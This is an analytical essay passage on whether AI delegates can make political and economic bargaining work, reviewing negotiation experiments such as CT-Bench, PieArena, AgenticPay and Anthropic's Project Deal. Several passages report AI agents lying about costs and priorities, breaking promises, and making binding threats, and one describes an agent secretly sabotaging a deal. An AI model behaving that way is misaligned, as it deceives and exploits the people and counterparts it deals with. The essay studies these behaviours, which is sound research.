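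Unequal wealth is a problem for bargaining even when the law is clear. A poor family might want at least $5,000 a year to put up with trucks on its street but be able to pay only $500 to keep them away, while using the street is worth $2,000 to the trucking company. Even if bargaining is free, the trucks stay out if the family holds the right and come in if the company does, because neither side can offer enough to change the other's mind. Krier recognises this problem and suggests publicly funded delegates for poor people, but a better delegate wouldn't give the family any more money. He would also settle some community questions by equal votes instead of payments, which removes the advantage of wealth but again lets majorities that hardly care outvote minorities that care a lot.

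If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, each can hold out for more. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which homeowners privately state the least they would accept and software turns their answers into a single offer. He says nobody would gain by exaggerating, because everyone would receive the same price.

The proposal has problems when people's losses differ. Take three homeowners who would accept $1,000, $2,000 and $9,000, and a developer who would pay $15,000 in total. The project is worth more to the developer than the $12,000 it costs the homeowners. But the lowest common price that all three would accept is $9,000 each, or $27,000 in total, which the developer won't pay. The third homeowner also sets that price, so they could gain by exaggerating after all. The club could instead give each homeowner the amount they asked for, but then all three would have a reason to ask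 for more.

Krier proposes two further safeguards. People who name high prices would pay a tax on them, and a group that blocked a project would have to compensate everyone who lost out as a result, such as tenants who would have had lower rents. The tax would discourage bluffing, but it would fall just as heavily on someone who sincerely couldn't bear to lose the view. The compensation rule would move a right from homeowners to tenants, because homeowners could no longer block a building for free. That may be a good policy, but it is a political decision about who owes what to whom, and the bargaining was supposed to start with that already decided.

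### Hidden information and too many offers

Free communication doesn't make people honest. A group's claims about how much it cares are usually what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies even when bargaining is free. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that let delegates share preferences without exposing the data behind them. These can protect a secret or prove a fact already on record, such as a bank balance, but no record shows how much an issue is worth to a group.

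When offers cost almost nothing to prepare, good ones can also get lost among bad ones. If an accepted offer is worth $1,000 to the sender and costs $20 to prepare, it's worth sending only if the chance of acceptance is at least 2%. If it costs two cents, a chance of one in 50,000 is enough, but the recipient still has to read each offer. Shahidi and colleagues point to employers who already receive large numbers of AI-written job applications and find it harder to pick out the right candidate. A party leader with 10,000 proposed vote trades would have the same difficulty.

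The recipient could use AI to screen offers, but senders would then use AI to write offers that pass the screen. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to reintroduce some barriers, for example by charging people for each post. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets websites charge AI agents that crawl their pages. Such fees would make people think before sending an offer, but they would also favour rich groups. A deposit that the recipient returns if the offer was serious would be fairer. A small fee or deposit would be better than a large one or none at all.

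Some barriers to bargaining may remain because someone profits from them. Rothschild warns that large platforms could restrict how agents communicate with outside services, which would keep customers from leaving and let the platforms take much of the gain.

### Promises that no court enforces

Coase could assume that a court would enforce the doctor's deal. Krier agrees that his system also needs a court, in case a trucking company agrees to a fee and then refuses to pay. But no court can make a legislator vote as promised, and no higher authority can hold a government to its word. The economist Daron Acemoglu calls this a failure of the "political Coase theorem". Rulers may turn down a reform that would make everyone richer because they would lose power, and the people who gained it couldn't credibly promise to compensate them afterwards.

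Krier replies that AI could audit public spending, look for signs of corruption and make broken promises more visible. This would help when a government fears embarrassment. It would have done little for the farm bill coalition in 2025, when Republicans openly cut food stamps because they had the votes.

In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) tested in a laboratory how much commitment matters. Participants reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even if they had to redistribute political power to use them. But only large improvements in commitment had a significant effect. Participants also cooperated more than predicted when commitment was weak, and less than predicted when it was strong. Slightly better monitoring of politicians may therefore achieve very little.

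Democracies also have a good reason to leave some political promises unenforceable. If a contract bound legislators to trade votes for the next ten years, voters couldn't end the trade by electing new legislators.

### Why more deals can mean more harm

Even if AI overcame all these obstacles, the more basic problem would remain that deals can harm outsiders. The noise in Coase's example affected only the doctor and the confectioner, so any deal that suited both was an improvement. When a deal would harm other people, the difficulty of making it may be their only protection.

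Take the earlier trade in which A and B gain 50 points between them and C loses 70. Let C now be 70 people who lose one point each, and let everyone who takes part in bargaining bear the same cost:

| Cost per person | What happens | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | A and B don't trade, because it would cost them 60 to gain 50 | 0 |
| 1 point | A and B trade, and nobody in C finds it worthwhile to object | −22 |
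| 0.1 points | C's members pay A and B 50 points not to trade | −7.2 |

A and B need at least 50 points to drop the deal, which is about 0.71 from each member of C. Paying this would leave each member at most 0.29 points better off, so they join the bargaining only if it costs each of them less than that. When the cost of bargaining falls from 30 points to 1, it is low enough for A and B to make the deal but still too high for C's members to join. When it falls to 0.1, C can protect itself, but it has to pay for protection that it used to get for nothing.

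Holcombe (2018) describes ordinary politics much as the middle row does. Insiders can bargain with each other and pass the costs on to people whom high transaction costs keep out. Krier proposes including everyone. He imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond to set a price for a factory's pollution. This could work very well if the factory needs their permission. But if the residents have to pay the factory to stop, each does best when the others pay, so a delegate that serves its own resident faithfully will hold back payment, however fast the delegates can communicate.

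Making bargaining easier may even add worse deals. When bargaining is hard, people pursue only deals that bring them large gains. Making it easier would mainly add trades with small gains for the traders, and in Jones's model of vote trading, such trades were also less likely to help the whole committee. In the Riker–Brams paradox, trading took no effort and nobody could break a deal, yet all three voters ended up worse off.

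Lower bargaining costs therefore help when a deal affects only the people who make it, or when those who would lose from it can refuse it, but they are not a gain in themselves.

### Barter among AI agents

AI agents may not find deals as easily as Krier hopes. Imas, an economist, and Krishnan, a blogger, tested language-model agents on pure exchange. Each agent started with its own good and had a different one as its target. It could take one action per round and succeeded if it ended up with the target good.

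This is hard because the agent that has what you want may not want what you have. With two agents, a swap solves the problem. With more, A may want B's good while B wants C's and C wants A's, so no direct swap satisfies both sides. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from one with two agents to 28 with eight and 66 with twelve. With eight to twelve agents, fewer than half of attempted transactions succeeded.

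Imas and Krishnan then tried a central planner, which helped slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs also helped less than expected, and the agents never used them as money, even though they said in conversation that this would be sensible. When the researchers set up an exchange with money, where agents could post bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100%.

If everyone could succeed on the exchange, a set of trades that satisfied everyone must have existed all along. A short program that knew what each agent had and wanted could have found it almost immediately, so the failures probably came more from how these agents worked together than from any basic limit on barter. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that capable agents will create good institutions for themselves. It also shows why trade between groups with different values is difficult to organise. Three political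 movements could easily be in the position of A, B and C, and if they find offers of money insulting, they need some other currency, such as a budget of votes.

### Contracts between AI agents

The barter agents could hand over their goods on the spot, but many deals require one side to act first and trust the other to return the favour. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game called CT-Bench to test whether binding contracts help AI agents with this problem.

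Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares and must give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue starts with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards, both can finish alone. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

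In the main version, players didn't exchange chips directly. They promised to pay for some of each other's later moves, and could break the promise. Six language models from 2025 each played against a copy of themselves, with these average results:

| | Both finish, using promises | Both gain, using promises | Both finish, swapping chips | Both gain, swapping chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 60% | 0% | 65% | 20% |
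| Contract in ordinary language | 57% | 9% | 53% | 13% |
| Contract to share points for finishing | 62% | 10% | 66% | 26% |
| Contract that pays for named squares automatically | 79% | 6% | 71% | 17% |

"Both gain" means that both players scored more than they could have without making a deal. It covers only the 40 boards where Blue depends on Red.

Without a contract, players broke 32% of their promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Contracts that made payment automatic raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. They helped less when players could swap chips immediately, as one would expect if they worked mainly by replacing trust.

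Contracts in ordinary language did worse. The AI judge that enforced them made only three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, but players relied on the contracts too much. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player, yet players often refused further trades because they already had a contract. A partial agreement can therefore be worse than none if it stops people from negotiating the rest.

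The results were poorest when Blue depended on Red, even though a deal that benefits both is easy to describe. If Red has a direct route, it uses six of its 16 chips and scores 70 points. If Blue is one red chip short, it scores nothing. Blue could offer two blue chips for one red chip, which would give Red 75 points and Blue 65. But an even swap leaves Red at 70, with no reason to trade, and about half of the contracts for named squares on these boards were even swaps. Automatic payment raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. When players could only pay for each other's moves, Red also had to find a new route across squares that Blue would pay for, which may explain why both gained so rarely.

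Enforcement therefore made deals more reliable but did not help the agents work out which deals to make. These models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and most played each board only once per contract type, so the low figures may already be out of date. Through *Scaling Trust*, the nearly £50 million programme behind Obadia's thesis, ARIA plans a more realistic test in which AI agents will run organisations that trade in a small physical economy.

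CT-Bench also shows why the weaker side may prefer to hide its position. In games with GPT-4.1 and contracts to share points, Red negotiated an average advantage of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position, but only 5.1 when they couldn't. Across the models, Red also gained an average advantage of 7.4 points from take-it-or-leave-it offers when Blue depended on Red.

### When commitment makes things worse

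A take-it-or-leave-it offer works only if the other side believes it. People often back down from their "final" offers, but an AI delegate might be able to prove that it won't back down. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni) examines what could happen when two AI agents can make such commitments before bargaining starts.

In the model, each of two agents chooses a program that sets its demand and its fallback if talks fail. Before choosing, an agent can commit to part of its strategy, find out what the other has committed to, or take more time to prepare. Once each knows the other's program, they bargain. If their demands are compatible, they divide what is at stake. If one has locked in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, both turn to their fallbacks, which may include conflict.

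Groups A and B could lose their trade this way. Their fallback is to split both issues evenly, for 50 points each, and the simple swap gives A 80 and B 70. A could commit to accepting no less than 85, which requires all of X and a quarter of Y. B could commit to accepting no less than 75, which requires all of Y and a sixth of X.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A 80, B 70 | A 66.7, B 75 |
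| A commits to 85 | A 85, B 52.5 | A 50, B 50 |

Either demand succeeds if the other group is flexible, because even the group that gives in gets more than 50. If both groups commit to their demands, they lose the whole gain from trade. Each would like to commit first and make sure the other knows. DiGiovanni points out that an agent might respond by refusing to look at the other's commitment, since a commitment it hasn't seen can't influence it. But the other agent might do the same, and then neither would learn that their demands were incompatible until it was too late.

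Commitments can also be conditional. A and B could each add a clause accepting the simple swap if their demands conflict. This would save the deal, as long as both clauses specified the same settlement. If A's clause specified a settlement that gave it 85 points and B's specified one that gave it 75, the clauses would conflict too, and the deal would still fail.

Firm commitments make threats more effective too. If A could do 40 points of damage to B but would lose 10 points doing it, B might ignore the threat, since A would gain nothing by carrying it out. If a program will carry it out automatically, B has a reason to give up as much as 40 points to avoid it. Contracts that enforce good trades will also enforce an agreement among sellers to keep prices high, or among a majority to make everyone else pay for its roads.

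DiGiovanni's model offers a way to think about these problems but no evidence of how often they would occur. It assumes that commitments are fully credible, that the agents have no private information and that only two of them interact at a time, which leaves out the value of a good reputation. It also leaves out the possibility that AI developers could train their systems not to make threats.

Enforcing only contracts that both sides have signed, as CT-Bench did, would not stop one side from binding itself to a demand or threat. A could sign a contract with an outsider that requires A to pay a ruinous penalty if it accepts less than 85 points from B. Both parties to that contract would have agreed to it, and A would be as firmly committed against B as if its demand alone were enforceable.

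## How well AI agents find mutually beneficial trades

Binding contracts help only if the agents have found a deal worth signing, and the agents in CT-Bench often hadn't. Other experiments test more directly how well AI agents find trades. The agents do better than business students in some of these experiments but capture less than half of the possible surplus in others, partly because the researchers measure success differently.

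### How researchers score a deal

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Researchers also calculate how much of the possible surplus the parties captured, how they divided it, and how far the deal was from the Pareto frontier, the set of deals where no party can do better without another doing worse.

These measures can disagree. Suppose groups A and B will split both issues evenly if they don't reach a deal, so each has a fallback of 50 points:

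| What they agree to | A | B | Share of possible surplus | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 0% | No |
| A gets three quarters of X and a quarter of Y | 65 | 60 | 50% | No |
| A gets X, B gets Y | 80 | 70 | 100% | Yes |
| A gets X and a quarter of Y | 85 | 52.5 | 75% | Yes |

All four count as agreements. The last one is on the frontier because B could gain only at A's expense. But A takes nearly all the benefit, and a quarter of the surplus is lost. If A and B could pay each other, they would do better with the simple swap, settling the difference in cash. Most of the experiments include money or something like it, which makes it easier to share the gains from a good trade.

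### Why a high agreement rate can mislead

In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on six negotiation games. In one game, two agents divide some books, hats and balls. Each agent has its own private values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each.

An agreement rate counts all deals as equally successful, even when one is better for both agents than another. Suppose two agents are dividing four books, one hat and one ball. The first values each book at 1 point, the hat at 4 and the ball at 2. The second values each book at 2 points and the hat and ball at 1 each. If each takes two books, the first takes the ball and the second takes the hat, they get 4 and 5 points. If the first takes the hat and ball and the second takes all the books, they get 6 and 8.

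The researchers trained the model to bargain without showing it how to bargain well. In each of four rounds, it played 400 games against an untrained copy of itself. The researchers then used the results to train a second model to predict how well a game would turn out after any given message, and adjusted the first model to write messages with better predicted outcomes.

In new games with books, hats and balls, the model's average score rose by about a third, from 0.52 to 0.70. Its agreement rate during training rose much less, from 81% to 87%. Each extra turn reduced the score by 10%, so part of the improvement came from faster deals, but the model also won more points. It learned to trade items worth little to it for items worth more, and made more use of what its partner had said. Because the training rewarded only the model's own points, it may also have learned to take more from its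 partner.

Another of the six games shows that agents can agree on a poor deal. Two parties negotiate over five features of a project, and both prefer the first option for every feature. Neither has to concede anything, but each is told that the other side probably wants the opposite. After training, the agents agreed in more than 95% of these games, but the trained model's average score never exceeded 0.71. It would have scored 1.31 with the best deal, even if the agents had taken five turns to reach it.

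Newer models can also accept deals worth less to them than their fallback. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over five issues, and one secretly tried to prevent a deal. A deal needed four of the five votes. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but in about two thirds of them an agent accepted a deal worth less to it than its fallback. With reasoning, the model agreed in 95.5% of games and made this mistake in about 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in only 47%, but its agents never accepted less than their fallback.

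*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with agents' warmth in a large competition at MIT. The researchers recruited 253 people to write instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents then held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The researchers rated how warm each set of instructions was. In the lease and job negotiations, which left room for trades across issues, warm agents earned more points and created more value than cold ones.

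The warm agents did so mainly by reaching more deals. When they reached a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents did and did not create significantly more value. Suppose a warm agent earns 60 points per deal and reaches a deal 90% of the time, while a cold agent earns 65 but reaches a deal only 75% of the time. The warm agent averages 54 points per negotiation and the cold agent about 49. Warmth seems to have prevented breakdowns without helping the agents find better trades. However, the competitors wrote their own instructions, so the warm and cold instructions may also have differed in other ways.

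### People, language models and a simple program

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI agents in identical games. The researchers recruited 216 Americans to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each game had two, three or four colours, and each player started with ten chips of each. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1.

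Each game had nine turns. On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accepted or refused. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see everyone's chips and all past offers. Each player kept the gain from one of their two games, chosen at random, in real money.

Suppose one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90 cents. If the first sells it for a green chip, which both value at 50 cents, the seller gains 30 cents and the buyer gains 40. Players can also trade red chips for blue ones directly, which is closer to a trade across issues.

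For each game, the researchers calculated the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off. A computer can do this quickly with linear programming if it knows everyone's values. The players didn't know everyone's values, so no group could be expected to reach 100% of that maximum.

The researchers then gave the same starting chips and values to groups of AI agents. Some used GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in May 2024. Others were "Bayesian" agents, programs written for this game. Each starts with the correct range of possible values for the other players. It makes the offer with the highest expected gain, which depends on the size of the gain and the chance that someone accepts. It then learns from the response. For example, if you refuse to give a green chip for a blue one, it infers that blue is worth no more than 50 cents to you.

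| Players | Share of possible surplus | Typical offers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Asked for more chips than they gave, and others often refused |
| People | 54–69% | Asked for about as many chips as they gave |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | Gave more chips than they asked for, and others usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Also often gave more than they asked for |

The ranges cover games with different numbers of colours. With three colours, GPT-4o captured 62% and people 59%, a negligible difference. But GPT-4o and people traded in different ways.

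People's preference for trading equal numbers of chips can rule out good trades. Suppose one player values blue chips at 60 cents and red chips at 90, while another values blue at 50 cents and red at 60. If the first player swaps one blue chip for one red, the second loses 10 cents, so only an uneven trade can help both. If the first player instead gives four blue chips for three red ones, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 20.

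GPT-4o's agents instead agreed too soon, often using up their chips on early trades. Qian and colleagues illustrate this with a player who values blue chips at 30 cents and red chips at 10. The player trades nine red chips for nine blue ones and gains $1.80. On the next turn, someone offers ten blue for ten red, which would have gained the player $2, but the player has only one red chip left.

The Bayesian agents assumed that the others would accept any offer that left them better off. This held because the others in their groups ran the same program, but few real negotiators would have that advantage, since people may reject an offer they consider greedy. The researchers never mixed people with AI agents, so it's unclear whether the Bayesian agents would have done as well with human partners. GPT-4o might also lose more by being generous to a tougher opponent.

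### When people can use AI but don't have to

Zhu and colleagues used the same game to test how people bargain with AI help. Their 243 participants played in 81 groups of three. Each group played one game with access to an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate, in random order. On every turn, each player decided privately whether to use the AI.

All three kinds of help ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qian and colleagues had found that this model couldn't reliably propose valid trades. With better prompts and a fixed output format, groups of agents using the model captured 59.5% of the possible surplus in simulations, compared with 53.7% for earlier groups of people. How well a model appears to negotiate can therefore depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

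| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in a group's share of the possible surplus | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Average joint gain from accepted offers made with AI | $3.20 | $2.90 | $3.29 |
| Average joint gain from accepted offers made without AI | $2.68 | $2.75 | $3.11 |

The other 21% of players wanted no AI at all. Many who preferred the advisor liked keeping control over their decisions.

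Of the three kinds of AI help tested, only access to the delegate significantly raised group surplus, and that result is fragile. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance was 3.3%, or 10% after correcting for the three tests. The groups without AI came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to play with or without it.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". The delegate's offers went straight to the other players, whereas players could reject or change the advisor's and coach's suggestions. In advisor games, players asked for help with 55% of their offers and changed 29% of the offers the advisor recommended, more often making them smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of those who consulted the coach about an offer then changed it. When the coach commented on a decision to accept or refuse,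 players stuck with their original choice 96% of the time.

Time pressure may have made people less willing to listen to the AI. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten of them to respond. The instructions also didn't mention that the AI was better at the game than most people.

But the filter can't be the whole explanation. About as many AI-assisted offers succeeded in advisor games (158) as in delegate games (160), and they created almost as much value. Most of the difference between the two kinds of game came from offers that people made on their own, which were worth $3.11 in delegate games and $2.68 in advisor games. The delegates' offers may have encouraged people to make better ones, or the better bargainers may have chosen to make their own offers when the only alternative was to give up control.

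The same doubt applies to the benefit for players without AI help. Players in delegate games who never used the delegate for an offer earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier games without AI, and did slightly better than those who used it. This may reassure people who fear that AI delegates will exploit those without one, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance even before the correction, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these players may have been better at the game.

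People may also have good reasons to reject an efficient offer. An even swap can show that someone is trustworthy, which matters more between parties who will meet again than between strangers who play three games online. Zhu and colleagues suggest letting a delegate act by default but giving its user a short time to veto each offer. For a political group, a veto would be worth having even if it meant losing some surplus, because a delegate that misunderstands the group's values could give away something the group cares about.

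### Negotiating several terms at once

Newer models' results in negotiations with several terms have ranged from very good to quite bad. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which agents negotiate over shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flats. The agents write to each other in ordinary language and must agree on the price and on terms such as delivery time or lease length.

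In these tasks, the price only moves money from one side to the other, and any extra value comes from the other terms. Suppose a lease can last from six to 18 months, and each extra month is worth $30 to the landlord but costs the tenant $10 in lost flexibility. Choosing 18 months instead of six creates $240 of extra value, and a lower rent can compensate the tenant. If they compromise on 12 months, they lose half of that value. AgenticPay values such terms at a constant rate per unit, so the best contract sets each term at one end of its range unless one side's gain equals the other's loss.

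Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open-weight models, with each model playing all the parties. The models ran out of time in at most 8.2% of tasks, but their deals captured on average only 57% to 67% of the largest possible surplus, with Gemini doing best. Claude came close to the frontier most often, in 21.2% of cases, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4, but many of those Claude deals were lopsided. No model reached deals that were both close to the frontier and reasonably fair more than 8.9% of the time. A deal on the frontier counted as fair only if it gave each side at least about 28% of the surplus.

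These results probably understate how well the models find trades. The agents had instructions to keep their preferences confidential, which makes it harder to discover that one side cares more about the lease and the other about the rent. Three quarters of the tasks also involved several buyers or sellers, and in those the researchers compared each deal with the best one that any buyer and seller could have made. Two agents could therefore agree on the best possible contract between them and still get a low score because a different pair had more to gain.

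*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger performance in exercises from a business school negotiation course. In one exercise, a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, pairs of students averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale of total surplus, while GPT-5 negotiating with itself averaged 0.960. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also beat the students, but Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse.

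The researchers then had the models keep track of what each side seemed to want and plan each round before writing a message. With this help, no model did significantly worse than the students. Grok 3 improved from 0.854 to 0.962, while GPT-5 barely changed. Weaker models apparently could find better trades but didn't unless prompted.

Some older models also couldn't work out what a deal was worth to them, which would make the deal hard to improve. GPT-4.1 calculated its own result correctly only 5.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5.

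GPT-5 also negotiated directly with students who had almost finished the course. When they haggled over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students got 53.8%, but their lead could easily be due to chance. They had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, so GPT-5 did well to match them. But the comparison included only 40 sessions, and the division of the surplus doesn't show whether the two sides found the best trade.

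AI agents may also lie less when they have more issues to trade. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50.4% when only the price was at stake and 23.3% when there were several issues. For OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the rates were 46.8% and 6.4%. An agent haggling over price has few ways to gain except by making claims about costs and other offers that the opponent can't check. With several issues, it can often gain more by finding out what the other side wants. But a model that lies about its priorities in a quarter of negotiations would still be a risky partner for a trade that depends on knowing them.

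AgenticPay and the job exercise used different tasks, instructions and scoring, so the difference between their results (57–67% and 96%) doesn't mean that GPT-5 is much better than the newer GPT-5.4. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, models captured 95% of the surplus before losses from delay, but there were only two terms to negotiate and only one side had a secret. Models seem to do better when there is little to discover than when both sides are hiding several priorities.

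### More parties and longer negotiations

Adding parties usually makes it harder to find good deals. In AgenticPay, the models' average score out of 100 fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 with more parties. The open-weight models lost the most, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than one point. The score rewards fairness and speed as well as surplus, so the decline doesn't measure missed trades alone.

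Agreements among many countries often result from a series of smaller deals. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Raedler and colleagues, 2026) models this process. On each turn, one party offers another a deal in which they commit to certain actions. They can't withdraw a commitment, and they receive their payoffs only at the end. Some goals bring partial benefits as parties commit to more of the required actions, while others bring none until parties have committed to every required action.

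Five of the games come from a climate negotiation exercise in which people played the roles of countries, so their position papers are not official government positions. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to turn the papers into lists of goals, actions and payoffs. The negotiators in the games were programs, not language models, and they used different rules to judge how useful a commitment would be.

| How the program judged a commitment | Change in total payoff compared with no negotiation |
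|---|---|
| Expects others to carry out credible threats, so secures progress early | +26.6 |
| Considers only the immediate payoff | +18.9 |
| Expects good outcomes to happen anyway, so avoids new risks | −82.7 |

The cautious program did badly in the climate games, where most goals benefited most parties. It was often the best program in computer-generated games where most goals were harmful, and did especially well when some offers looked attractive but led to large losses later. A strategy that works well in one negotiation can therefore do badly in another, and negotiators may not know in advance which kind they face.

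Two programs that learned by playing did worse than not negotiating at all in a set of large generated games. The test was hard for them because they got no feedback until the end. They failed because an unfinished agreement is difficult to judge, not because of hidden information, since every party knew everyone else's preferences. The results are totals across all parties, so a country can lose even when the total is positive.

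### From points to values

These experiments used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Today's best models are considerably stronger, so the low scores will probably improve. But stronger models alone will not make the games more like conflicts over values.

Almost every agent in these experiments received a list of issues and a number for how much each one mattered. Real groups may be unable or unwilling to provide such numbers. *PieArena* acknowledges this problem and gives money against safety as an example of a trade-off people may consider taboo. An agent that bargains well with assigned numbers could still offer a settler money for land and make the conflict worse.

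Money also makes the games easier. A green chip is worth the same to everyone, and a lower rent can compensate a tenant for almost anything in the lease. Opponents in a moral conflict may have nothing that both sides value and would accept as payment. They would then have to find a package that both sides accept as it stands, like A and B's simple swap, which is harder than finding the deal with the largest total value and dividing that value afterwards.

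The agents were also given a fixed list of issues, whereas the negotiators between Israel and Egypt had to work out what the issues were. Language models may be good at this, since they can read thousands of speeches and interviews to see why people hold a position, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Most of the games also leave out the people a negotiator would represent. A player who trades ten red chips doesn't have to persuade party members that the trade was right. The games usually don't count harm to outsiders either. When Sarker and colleagues' agents pass a deal with four votes out of five, the fifth party can lose, but unlike an outsider, it has a vote. The chip players also care only about their own chips, so their games don't test bargaining between people like Victoria and Paul, where Victoria cares about what Paul eats.

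Some of the skills should still carry over, because a negotiator in any conflict has to infer what the other side cares about, keep track of several issues and calculate whether a package is better than the fallback. The better models can do this when the preferences are clear. If both groups told the same AI mediator how much weight they put on each issue, finding the best package could be as simple as the calculation that Qian and colleagues used to set their upper limit.

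A closer test would recruit people who really disagree, such as Pelc's donors on either side of the abortion debate, and give each an AI delegate. The delegates could negotiate over where real donations go, including to causes that neither donor had thought of. Each donor would then accept the deal or keep their original plan. The researchers wouldn't need to assign points, because a deal that both donors chose over their own plans would be a gain by each donor's own values.

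## Unequal AI negotiators and faithful representation

If each donor in such an experiment had an AI delegate, one delegate might be the better bargainer and take most of the gain. A delegate might also bargain well for something its donor doesn't want. Giving one donor a stronger model leaves the other with a smaller share of the gain, and it doesn't keep the model from bargaining for the wrong thing unless the model also learns more about its own donor.

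### What a better agent is worth

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the advantage of a better agent in a market for employees' belongings. The 69 participants, all from the San Francisco office, each had $100 to spend. In interviews of less than ten minutes, they told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking back with anyone.

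The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged goods for real in only one all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The other three were for comparison.

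| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 points higher, but not statistically significant |
| Average fairness rating of deals (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |

The two price effects come from 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. If the effects are additive, the same item costs about $5.13 more when an Opus agent sells it to a Haiku agent than when a Haiku agent sells it to an Opus agent, which is about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

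Unlike the higher prices, the two additional deals might be real gains from trade, but Opus agents may also have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Project Deal is therefore better evidence about how agents divide the gains than about their size.

The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 ranked their Opus results higher while 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If each person had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three. A difference of a couple of dollars may not matter between colleagues, but the same percentage would matter a great deal in a wage settlement. It might be just as hard to notice there, because nobody can observe the deal that a better agent would have made.

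People also couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain aggressively. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, aggressive instructions made no significant difference for sellers. The instructions didn't help buyers either.

### Larger gains, less equally shared

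A Princeton senior thesis, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), studies how results change as one side's model improves. It uses three games, in which agents divide up items, negotiate a diplomatic accord or decide together which public projects to fund. It ranks models by their scores on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. It compares the results of the first two games with the Nash bargaining solution to judge whether a stronger agent took too much. For the funding game, it instead uses a rule under which those who value a project more pay more of its cost.

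More capable models generally earned more in all three games. The conference version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models, finds that greater capability increases both the parties' joint gains and the amount strong agents take from weak ones. Current models already differ enough in capability that play between them can shift from fair to exploitative.

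Both effects can appear in a single negotiation. Suppose two mediocre agents for groups A and B agree to give A three quarters of X and a quarter of Y, so that A gets 65 points and B gets 60. A then switches to a much better agent, which wins all of X and a quarter of Y, and A gets 85 points while B gets 52.5. The total gain over the even split rises from 25 points to 37.5, but B's share of it falls from 10 points to 2.5. B still does better than with no deal, but worse than when both agents were mediocre.

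The two versions seem to disagree about treaties. The thesis finds the clearest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games, while the conference version reports that the treaty game is more stable than the other two when the negotiators have unequal capabilities. Both could be true if the stronger side takes an unfair share of a treaty but that share hardly grows as the capability gap widens.

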